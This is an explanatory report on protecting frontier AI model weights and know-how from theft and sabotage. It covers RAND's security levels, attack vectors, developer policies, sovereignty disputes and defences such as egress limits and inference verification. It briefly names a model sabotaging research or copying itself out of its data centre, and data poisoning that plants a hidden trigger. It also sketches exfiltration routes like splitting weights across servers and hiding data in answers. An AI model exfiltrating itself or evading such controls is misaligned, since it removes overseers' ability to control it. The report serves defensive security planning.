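# Security and sovereignty requirements in frontier AI development, and their cost to capability work

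## What has to be protected, from whom, and what sovereignty adds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. The few companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each have to divide their people, computing power and time. Most of the effort goes into capability work, which is the research, training and engineering that make models able to do more or bring them to customers sooner. Some has to go into protecting the models from theft and sabotage. Governments add their own demands, often under the heading of sovereignty, a word that covers several different things.

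### What a thief could take

A developer makes a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's predictions. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. Most copies sit in data centres, though some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, according to *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-lead of a cross-industry task force on protecting AI from hostile states.

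*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), singles out the weights because they combine everything costly about a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rival that wanted to reproduce either model without stealing it would need its own computing power, data and know-how. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights file itself, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words.

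Nobody can recall a stolen weight file. While a model stays on its developer's servers, customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close an account. The developer can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine. The holder can duplicate it at almost no cost and, as Thiergart points out, can remove the safety training the developer added before release. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

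Attackers can also steal know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better way to clean training data or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who steals weights has a working model at once, while one who steals an insight needs chips, data and engineers to use it, but can then build better models, perhaps over several generations. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to train a model towards better answers. An adversary who had learned this method before publication would not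 have gained a model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a developer can hope to notice or block their transfer. An insight is harder to protect because it may be only a few lines of code, or something a stranger overhears in a phone call.

Training data and outputs need protection for other reasons. Developers scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they have less exclusive control over it. The greater worry is tampering. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the same task force, lists inputs among the critical assets because an attacker could use them to plant a hidden flaw in the model. It also lists outputs, the answers a model gives, because a rival can train its own model on them. This technique, called distillation, copies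 some of the model's ability without access to the weights. It is hard to prevent because the developer sells those answers.

### Three aims, and the difference from safety

Security engineers usually work towards three aims, and Thiergart and colleagues adopt all of them for frontier AI.

- Confidentiality means that secrets stay with the people entitled to them. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.
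- Integrity means that nobody has secretly altered the model or what went into it. An attacker who slips doctored examples into the training data, so that the finished model misbehaves on a secret cue, has broken integrity even though nothing left the building.
- Availability means that the systems work when their owner needs them. An attacker who disables a computing cluster halfway through a training run has broken it.

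RAND's 2024 study covers only the first aim, and only for weights. Thiergart expects sabotage to matter more once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, because a developer that lost weeks at that point might never catch up. She concedes that nobody knows how long recovery would take, so her argument is a reason to prepare for sabotage but hardly a forecast. The aims can also conflict. At RAND's highest level of protection, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault.

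Security concerns who can reach a model and its parts, while safety concerns what the model does in use, such as whether it refuses to help build a weapon or pursues ends its developer never intended. A model can behave well and still sit on an unguarded server. But the two problems overlap, because someone who steals a model can undo its safety training. A model that tried to sabotage research or copy itself out of the data centre would also be a kind of insider threat, meaning a threat from someone with legitimate access. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against hostile states would cover much of that danger, but their draft has no measures aimed specifically at a misbehaving model.

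### Five attackers and five levels

How much protection is needed depends on the attacker. RAND's study sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand the attack class with the same number. Companies and later standards use this scale, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026.

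| Attacker | Resources for one operation, at most roughly | What the matching level should stop |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | One person with some security expertise, several days, $1,000; no existing infrastructure or access | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000; personal infrastructure, no existing access | SL2: likely stops most professional attacks of moderate effort or without a specific target |
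| OC3: criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major attack infrastructure; insiders have far less money and skill but significant access | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million; vast infrastructure and state help such as legal cover | SL4: likely stops most standard operations of this kind |
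| OC5: the most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion; access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly stop most of these operations |

The wording grows more cautious down the table, and the word "most" matters because a state can try repeatedly. The top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a defence stopped 95 per cent of them, to take an illustrative figure, a state that made ten independent attempts would still have about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting through at least once.

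RAND groups disgruntled employees with criminal syndicates in OC3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although some of the measures differ. As a result, SL2 makes no allowance for insiders, whom RAND regards as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked them how feasible 38 methods of attack would be for each class of attacker. According to the press release for the study (RAND, 2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures sufficient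 against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lower half of the scale is therefore much better supported than the upper half. RAND also said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

Developers choose the level for each model in their own policies, since the scale does not prescribe one. They usually set capability thresholds, which require stronger protection once a model can do certain things. A company may also choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who built a parallel set of levels for insights, imagine a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2.

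### Why protection competes with capability work

A researcher testing whether a new training recipe makes a model better at programming needs direct use of the weights and expects to change the code many times a day. Under the draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues, such work happens only inside a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network where all code must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it runs. Every small change then waits for approval. But the company cannot simply waive the rule for people in a hurry, because it also stops a dishonest employee from running a program that copies the weights out.

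Some of RAND's experts insisted that model weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND thinks narrower software interfaces could significantly ease the trade-off between security and access, because most uses of a model do not require unrestricted access to the whole weights file.

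### Three demands that go by the name of sovereignty

Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) attributes the confusion about the word "sovereignty" to different people using it with different goals and wanting to control different layers of technology, from power stations to finished models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses an earlier division of sovereignty into four types, including a state's control over what crosses its borders and its effective authority at home. Three practical demands matter most for companies that build frontier models.

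In one sense, sovereignty means that rivals cannot take a nation's models. This is the security problem already described, except that the victim is a country instead of a company. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, a co-author of the RAND study, proposes a national effort to bring American AI to the top of the security scale.

Another demand is that the state can use and command the models. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon believed private vendors should not dictate how it uses technology it has acquired.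 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, an emergency law on industrial production, to compel Anthropic to supply the model, and days later designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one statute as unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The appeals majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, which is a worry about availability, with the state as the user. The San Francisco judge had found that Anthropic has no backdoor into models already deployed in national security systems. That finding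 addresses the fear of remote interference, but not the fear that a model might refuse a task because of its training. Neither fear concerns theft, so a company could reach SL5 and still fail to satisfy the Pentagon.

The remaining demand is that a country can obtain, run and control AI without foreign permission, which is what AI sovereignty usually means outside the United States. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for customers everywhere. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) attributes the shutdown to a US export-control directive that restricted both models to US nationals, even within Anthropic's own workforce. European customers lost access even though, here too, no theft was involved.

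European researchers called the Anthropic shutdown a wake-up call but disagreed about the remedy. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe must develop and operate its own capable models, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that it can match the American ones and would secure access through contracts and trade policy. Their dispute follows Stanford HAI's distinction between self-sufficiency and a looser strategic autonomy. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals and chips to data and talent, which also limits what a national model project can achieve by itself.

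Meeting one of these demands can defeat another. With the June directive, Washington exercised state command and Europe lost control. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) warns that American developers are also at risk, because until Congress acts, their flagship products can disappear from the market with little notice. A country that wants to run a foreign frontier model on its own machines needs another copy of the weights, at another site that somebody has to guard. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) recommends open-source AI as a way to widen a country's choices without losing access to frontier capacity. An open-weight model, which anyone may download, frees its users from needing the supplier's permission, but it gives up the first demand entirely because public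 weights cannot be protected from theft.

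## Deciding how much security a model needs

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to decide how well to guard them. Too little security leaves a dangerous model open to theft, while too much takes up research time for little benefit. A developer can choose a security target in five steps.

1. **List the assets and where they are.** RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's own internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and machines that another organisation runs. A thief will look for the weakest of them. Published models come off the list, because nobody gains by guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download. Know-how needs its own entry, since it is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal it.

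2. **Name the attackers worth stopping.** The classes OC1 to OC5 are a starting point, and RAND expects each company to adjust them to its own circumstances. One common mistake is to judge a state by the price of an attack. A new way to break into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to develop, but a state that already owns one pays far less to use it again. RAND also assumes a foreign state working in secret, so a company whose own government is willing to hack or raid firms at home has a harder task.

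3. **State the harm if each attacker succeeds.** What counts is what the thief could do with the model and could not do without it. A government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that coaches beginners, while a small extremist group could gain a great deal.

4. **Choose the level.** The company finds the strongest attacker whose success it could not accept and takes the security level with the same number. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

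5. **Fix the date by which the level must hold.** The danger begins when the weights acquire the ability, which may be months before any customer sees the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes an OpenAI rule that reflects this. For a model with "High" capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before deployment, but security controls already during development.

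Companies easily neglect the question of when a model will need stronger security. In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but the target date for its broadest set of security improvements is 1 July 2027. If the early forecast proves right, its systems could have this ability some months before those improvements are in place. Some measures also take too long to put in place. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

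### The 38 attack vectors

To name its attackers, a company needs some idea of what each can do. RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Only five are specific to AI. RAND included a route if it found evidence of a successful real attack, if several experts reported attacks that had not been made public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely.

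RAND then scored each class of attacker's chance of success by each route on a scale of 1 to 5. Each score covers a band of 20 percentage points, from 1 for a chance of up to 20 per cent to 5 for a chance of more than 80 per cent. The table gives the scores for one route from each category.

| Category (number of routes) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a software flaw that its maker does not know about | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
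| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Exploiting flaws in its code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Finding existing flaws in the machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Difficult access to data or networks (3) | Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
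| Physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Attacking through services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The row on machine-learning software contains the example that RAND gave the press, which compared only an amateur with the most capable state, but the scores in between are at least as useful. A lone professional has a 20 to 40 per cent chance, and a criminal syndicate has a 60 to 80 per cent chance, the same as a state in a standard operation. A company that treated this route as a threat only from states would overlook both the professional and the syndicate.

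Of the 32 experts RAND consulted, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and only two specialised in insider threats. The experts first estimated the chances that attacks would succeed, then proposed corrections to provisional scores and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attack routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. RAND describes the final figures as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average, and it rejected any claim that known attacks contradicted.

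Each score rates a single operation by the most capable attacker in the class against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. If a route consists of beating a particular defence, the experts assumed the company had that defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, which may be why a military takeover gets only a 2 for the strongest states, even though they have plenty of soldiers.

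### What the estimates can support

The scores work well for deciding what to defend against first. RAND used them this way, introducing a defence against each route at the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1. In its table, nine routes score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for states, although RAND counts eight in the accompanying text. They include placing an agent among job candidates and reading secrets from a machine's stray electromagnetic signals. A company aiming for SL3 can leave defences against these routes for later.

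The experts' estimates mostly agreed on ordinary hacking but differed widely on physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers and human spies. Most experts agreed that the uncertainty about AI-specific attacks was large. RAND marked all five AI-specific attacks, along with password cracking and the tricking of staff, as routes whose feasibility could change very quickly, so a developer should recheck those 2024 scores before using them in a 2026 plan.

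Nobody can turn the scores into the probability that a particular company will lose its weights. If a theft needed three independent steps, each with a score of 4 (a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success), the thief's chance would be between 22 and 51 per cent. But the steps are not independent, since an attacker who bribes the right administrator may need no other step, and one who fails can try another route. A company with SL3 protection is also a much harder target than the experts assumed. Even a score of 1 is only limited reassurance against an attacker who can try repeatedly, because it could mean a 1 per cent chance or a 15 per cent chance.

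Counting known attacks would make states look weaker than they are. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Expert judgement is therefore probably the best evidence available on the strongest attackers, but outsiders can do little to check it.

### How company policies set thresholds

Company policies deal mostly with harm, the third step. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, eleven include measures to secure weights and nine set capability thresholds. Cohere and NVIDIA have security measures but no thresholds, and the South Korean company Naver has neither. The thresholds for biological weapons vary from company to company. In the table, the Anthropic row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the others from METR's excerpts.

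| Policy | Whom the model must help, and with what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | People with basic technical training, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No baseline in the threshold |
| OpenAI, version 2, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant background, to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources, adding to expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
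| Microsoft, "High" | An expert with a novel threat, or a moderately skilled person with a known one | No baseline in the threshold |

All four thresholds describe the person the model helps, who need not be the person who steals it. If a criminal group steals a model that is dangerous in the hands of novices and posts it online, every novice can get it. A company that protected the model only against theft by novices would be defending against the wrong attacker, so a useful policy must also specify which attackers the model's security should stop.

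Anthropic does this most explicitly, but it separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. At the threshold in the table, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights, and plans to keep or improve its existing protections, known as ASL-3. A further threshold covers models that could give a well-funded team seeking novel weapons the help it would otherwise have to get by recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. There Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", while its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. The policy names its strongest attacker in the recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally because it thinks the least careful developers would then set the pace.

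The recommendation for automated research is harder to reconcile with RAND's scale. Anthropic wants a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It suggests this would probably mean about SL4. But SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by states, and a model that could do the work of a leading research team is a likely target for a top-priority operation. Anthropic does tell developers to plan for the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime, which points towards SL5 for this model.

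Other companies' threshold clauses are less specific. OpenAI requires "appropriate security controls" for a model that reaches High, but doesn't specify there which attacker they should stop. Amazon similarly promises "appropriate safeguards", and xAI describes thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize". Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. Meta asks how far a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Microsoft grades models from low to critical. These three definitions describe dangerous abilities, so a developer still has to decide which attacker to defend against and what level of security that requires. However, METR noted in its first comparison, in August 2024, that every policy it studied promised to protect more capable models against more sophisticated thieves.

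The wording of a security commitment affects what an outsider can test. A company that promises to withstand criminal syndicates can hire a team with similar skills to try to break in. Nobody can say in advance what would count as failure if the company promises only "appropriate controls".

### Anthropic's narrower ASL-3 standard

Naming an attacker also makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its target. Anthropic's first policy matched levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. ASL-3 has one standard for deployment and another for security. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, Anthropic rewrote a footnote about which attackers the security standard covers.

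According to Anthropic, the earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer covered skilled employees acting for themselves or for criminals, or employees whom a state had recruited or coerced without much sophistication.

The change matters because SL3 is meant to stop insiders, even a senior member of the research team. After May 2025, a model could meet the ASL-3 security standard and still fall short of SL3, even though both are numbered 3. The excluded risk is realistic. RAND's experts estimated that attackers in OC3 had a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success with bribery or extortion.

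The obvious criticism is that Anthropic changed the standard to fit its practice. A standard does not constrain a company that can delete any part it cannot meet. Anthropic called the revision minor and gave no reason for it in its public notice, so readers cannot tell from the notice whether the company had reassessed the threat or found the defence too hard.

There is a reasonable case for a narrower standard. A researcher who has legitimate access and understands the monitoring is very hard to stop without taking access away from many colleagues, and it is better for a company to state a gap than to claim protection it cannot deliver. Anthropic had also planned measures against insiders as part of ASL-3 in October 2024: an insider threat programme, a rule that more than one person must authorise access to weights, and simulated insider attacks. But these are reasons to announce the gap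 prominently and explain it, which a footnote in a "minor revision" does not do. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic committed to avoid weakening the goals in its safety roadmap simply because it cannot achieve them. Outsiders can hold it to that commitment only if it explains each change when it makes it.

### Does theft matter if open-weight models soon catch up?

Another objection is that protecting a model achieves little if another developer soon publishes an open-weight model of the same ability, because a thief gains only the time in between. Suppose, for illustration, that open-weight models trail by six months. Someone who steals a model four months after its completion then gets a two-month head start, and strong protection looks expensive if that is all it prevents.

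For some harms the objection is largely right. A company that loses an ageing model to a competitor loses an advantage that would soon have disappeared anyway. Similarly, once a model that is equally helpful with known biological weapons is free to download, guarding the closed one no longer keeps that ability from anyone. Until then, protection gives laboratories and governments time to prepare. The relevant lag is the one for that particular ability rather than the average across abilities, because an open-weight model may match a closed one at programming and remain far worse at virology, especially if its developer removed dangerous material from the training data.

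The objection is weaker against a thief who steals repeatedly. In the example, someone who steals every new model stays close to the frontier for as long as the thefts continue, rather than six months behind like someone who waits for open-weight releases. This matters most for AI research, where a better model helps to build the next one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the rate of progress. At that rate, a six-month lead would represent as much progress as a twelve-month lead did before.

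The objection that freely available models will soon catch up anyway does not hold for sabotage. If a hospital or ministry relies on a model with a hidden flaw, the existence of an equally capable free model does not help it. How quickly other models catch up may also depend on security. If rivals catch up partly by stealing know-how or copying outputs, weaker protection shortens the lag that the objection assumes.

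Policies differ on whether to take into account the risk that other developers' models already create. OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Under either baseline, a model that has crossed the threshold stays across it, however many equally capable models other developers publish. Anthropic allows the argument that its models add little to the risks others already create, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If it relies on that argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. This approach is sensible because the company has to defend the argument for a particular model and a particular harm.

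### A worked example

Heron is a hypothetical model whose developer expects to finish training it on 1 September 2027 and to sell access over the internet. Tests on earlier models suggest that Heron will help people with an undergraduate science degree to produce a known biological weapon. No open-weight model offers this help. Heron will speed up the developer's own research only slightly.

The developer's list of assets covers Heron's weights in the training cluster, in the research environment and on the servers that answer customers. It also covers the copies saved during training and an internal version without the usual refusals. Heron's training recipe has a separate entry and its own security level. The developer removes an older model that it has already published.

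Lone hackers will try to break into a developer's systems because they try to break into everyone's. Criminal groups could sell the model's weights or demand a ransom, and a disgruntled employee could post them online. Intelligence agencies will probably be interested too.

If a criminal or an employee releases Heron's weights, thousands of people could gain dangerous help at once, and the developer could never recall the weights. A state with a weapons programme would learn little about known weapons from Heron, although it would save some research costs. The developer decides that it can tolerate theft by such a state but not a public leak.

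The weights need SL3 because the strongest attackers that must be kept out are in OC3. SL2 is not enough because it does not account for insiders.

The developer expects a partly trained version to cross the biological threshold around 1 June 2027, three months before training ends. If the controls take nine months to install, work must begin by 1 September 2026. If it started in December, the dangerous weights would lack SL3 protection for three months unless the developer delayed training.

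Different assumptions would change the answer:

- If Heron could replace the scarce specialists needed for a novel weapon, even a state programme would gain something it lacked. The target would rise to SL4, in line with Anthropic's recommendation for the industry.
- If Heron could do most of the developer's own research, the strongest states might make its theft a top priority. That points to SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024, so the developer would have to postpone the model or accept a gap openly.
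- If another company published a model that gave the same biological help, a leak of Heron would add little to the danger. SL2 might then be enough against theft, but the developer would need a separate answer for sabotage.
- If a customer wanted to run Heron on its own machines, the level would stay the same. The customer's site would have to reach SL3 before the weights arrived.

The weakest assumption is that the developer can tolerate theft by a state. It holds only if the state keeps the weights to itself. If an agency passed them to an allied militia or lost them to hackers, the result could be the public leak that the developer set out to prevent. A developer that thought this likely would need SL4 even for the original Heron.

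## Protecting the weights

Once a developer has chosen a security level, it usually starts with the least burdensome measures and adds stricter ones later. The early measures reduce the number of places and people a thief can target. The later ones are designed to keep the weights from leaving even if someone has already broken in. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a frontier developer worked through this sequence.

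### Copies, people and programs

A thief will look for the worst-guarded copy of the weights, so a developer deletes leftover copies, keeps the others in a few approved places and encrypts them, as RAND recommends in a list of security controls for AI. This is less convenient for researchers, who have to run their work where the weights are stored. The developer also has to keep enough backups to survive a fire or a failed disk. Copies on other companies' machines are the hardest to remove, because a developer that sells its models through cloud providers needs them there. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and protection against insiders.

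The next step is to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. Thiergart and colleagues list the kinds of work that need direct access: training, running the model, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and interpretability research (examining a model's inner workings). Everyone else can send the model questions through an interface that never exposes the weights, so someone who steals a salesperson's password gets no closer to them than a customer. The drawback is that staff who occasionally need more access, for instance to find out why a model gives strange answers, now have to ask a colleague.

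People who keep access can still lose their passwords or turn dishonest, so developers add two-person approval. An Anthropic employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for each request. The permission expires automatically. This stops a thief with one stolen account or a dishonest employee acting alone, but not two people who collude. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance Thiergart and colleagues reprint, suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. NIST also tells organisations to consider what happens when someone must act immediately. An engineer who has to repair a failed training run at three in the morning, for example, needs a second authorised person available to approve access.

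Two-person approval matters more at Anthropic than the wording of its standard suggests, because it may well stop insiders whom Anthropic does not promise to stop. The standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines by access instead of skill, as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees who use the approval system.

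An attacker without permission to access the weights may try to run a program on the computer of someone who has it. The usual defence is to block all software that isn't on an approved list. Anthropic does this on company devices and plausibly claims that it blocks "less sophisticated malware". For code that handles weights or security, it requires extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change and a named team responsible for critical parts. These measures make staff wait longer to try a new tool or merge a change. To limit the delay, Anthropic has Claude help review routine changes. It says the new rules have not significantly slowed its engineers, but gives no measurements.

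Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to fool an AI reviewer. Anthropic uses Claude to review mostly less sensitive files, which seems the right place to accept that risk.

### How much work SL3 takes

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, sets out 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, covering 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from a NIST catalogue that many high-security organisations already follow, so a company that uses the catalogue should already have done part of the work. RAND designed the controls so that a company could install them step by step within six to 12 months. The nine months assumed for Heron, the hypothetical model, fall in the middle of that range. But the range is a design goal, and a developer that does not know where all its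 copies of the weights are could easily take longer.

Anthropic counts more than 100 controls in its ASL-3 programme. This number doesn't show how much of what RAND wants Anthropic has done, because one organisation may count a whole monitoring system as a single control while another splits it into ten. Gaps in coverage are more informative. The programme excludes some insiders from the threats it covers, and in May 2025 Anthropic listed "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the things it still had to reduce. An exception might be an old server that cannot run the approval software, which an attacker would look for however many controls protect the other servers.

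Anthropic notes that most of its measures are common at other security-conscious companies. It describes one measure, a limit on how fast data can leave, as more specific to model weights.

### Limiting what can leave

A sensible first step in limiting outgoing traffic is to block all outgoing connections by default and allow only those on a list. A hostile program that gets onto a server then cannot simply upload files to an attacker's address or contact it for instructions. Researchers notice this control quickly because they routinely download software packages and datasets from the internet, and each new source now needs approval or an internal copy. Default blocking does not stop data from leaving through allowed connections. For example, if a server is allowed to answer customers, an attacker who controls it can pose as a customer and receive data that way.

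An egress limit caps how much data can leave in a given time, including over permitted routes. It works because frontier models are so large. The minimum time for a theft is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), roughly the speed of a home broadband connection, the transfer takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 Mbit/s, it takes about 93 days.

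| Size of the file | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (a trillion parameters at one byte each) | 22 hours | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| 250 GB (compressed to a quarter, for illustration) | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 7.6 months |
| 100 GB (compressed to a tenth, for illustration) | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 93 days |

The times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance day and night, but that would leave no room for legitimate traffic, and somebody would notice. Anthropic therefore also monitors bandwidth, and unusual use triggers a block. In 2025 it called its limits preliminary, but expected them eventually to become so low that a thief would struggle to finish before being caught, even after compromising much of the company's other security. It also said that setting the limits had already helped by forcing it to find out how data left its systems.

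The limit has to apply to the combined data leaving all servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Even with a seemingly very strict limit of 100 kbit/s per server, the servers could together send 1,000 Mbit/s, which is enough to transfer 1 TB in a little over two hours.

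Compression is a more serious problem because it reduces the size on which the defence depends. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their versions must work quickly every time a customer asks a question. A thief only has to restore the model once, and can spend a lot of time and computing power doing it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses this difference to compress weights much further than usual, and concludes that thefts which would have taken months may take days. At 1 Mbit/s in the table, for example, a tenfold reduction cuts 93 days to nine. A developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest version of the model that a thief would still find useful, which it can only find out by trying to compress its own weights. The paper also recommends forensic watermarking, a hidden mark in the weights that may help an owner prove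 in court where a stolen model came from, though it does not help recover the model.

A company also cannot set an egress limit below the traffic its customers need. Suppose a service sends out 1 TB of text a day, the figure Rinberg and colleagues use in their example. That is an average of 93 Mbit/s, and an attacker who could use all of that bandwidth could steal a 1 TB model in a day. With a limit of 1 Mbit/s, the company could deliver only about 1 per cent of its answers. An egress limit is therefore much more useful around a training cluster, which has little reason to send out large files, than around the servers that handle customer traffic.

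Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce legitimate traffic. A company can remove the reasoning text a model produces before its answer, combine many results into one, or have its best model send out a short experimental plan for less capable models to carry out elsewhere. These ideas are practical for internal research, though researchers outside the protected area would no longer see everything the model wrote. They are less useful to a company that sells long answers.

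### Checking that answers come from the model

A developer that has to let customer traffic through can try to check what it contains. Simple filters look for unnatural text or long strings of numbers, but an attacker can hide data in ordinary-looking sentences. Inference verification, which checks that an answer is the one the expected weights would have produced, is a more promising defence.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely every possible token is, and the server picks one at random, favouring the likely ones. The server generates its random choices from a number called a seed, so someone with the same weights, prompt and seed should be able to reproduce the answer. In inference verification, a trusted second machine recalculates which tokens the server should have picked for a sample of answers. An attacker who hides data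 in an answer by choosing different tokens will create mismatches.

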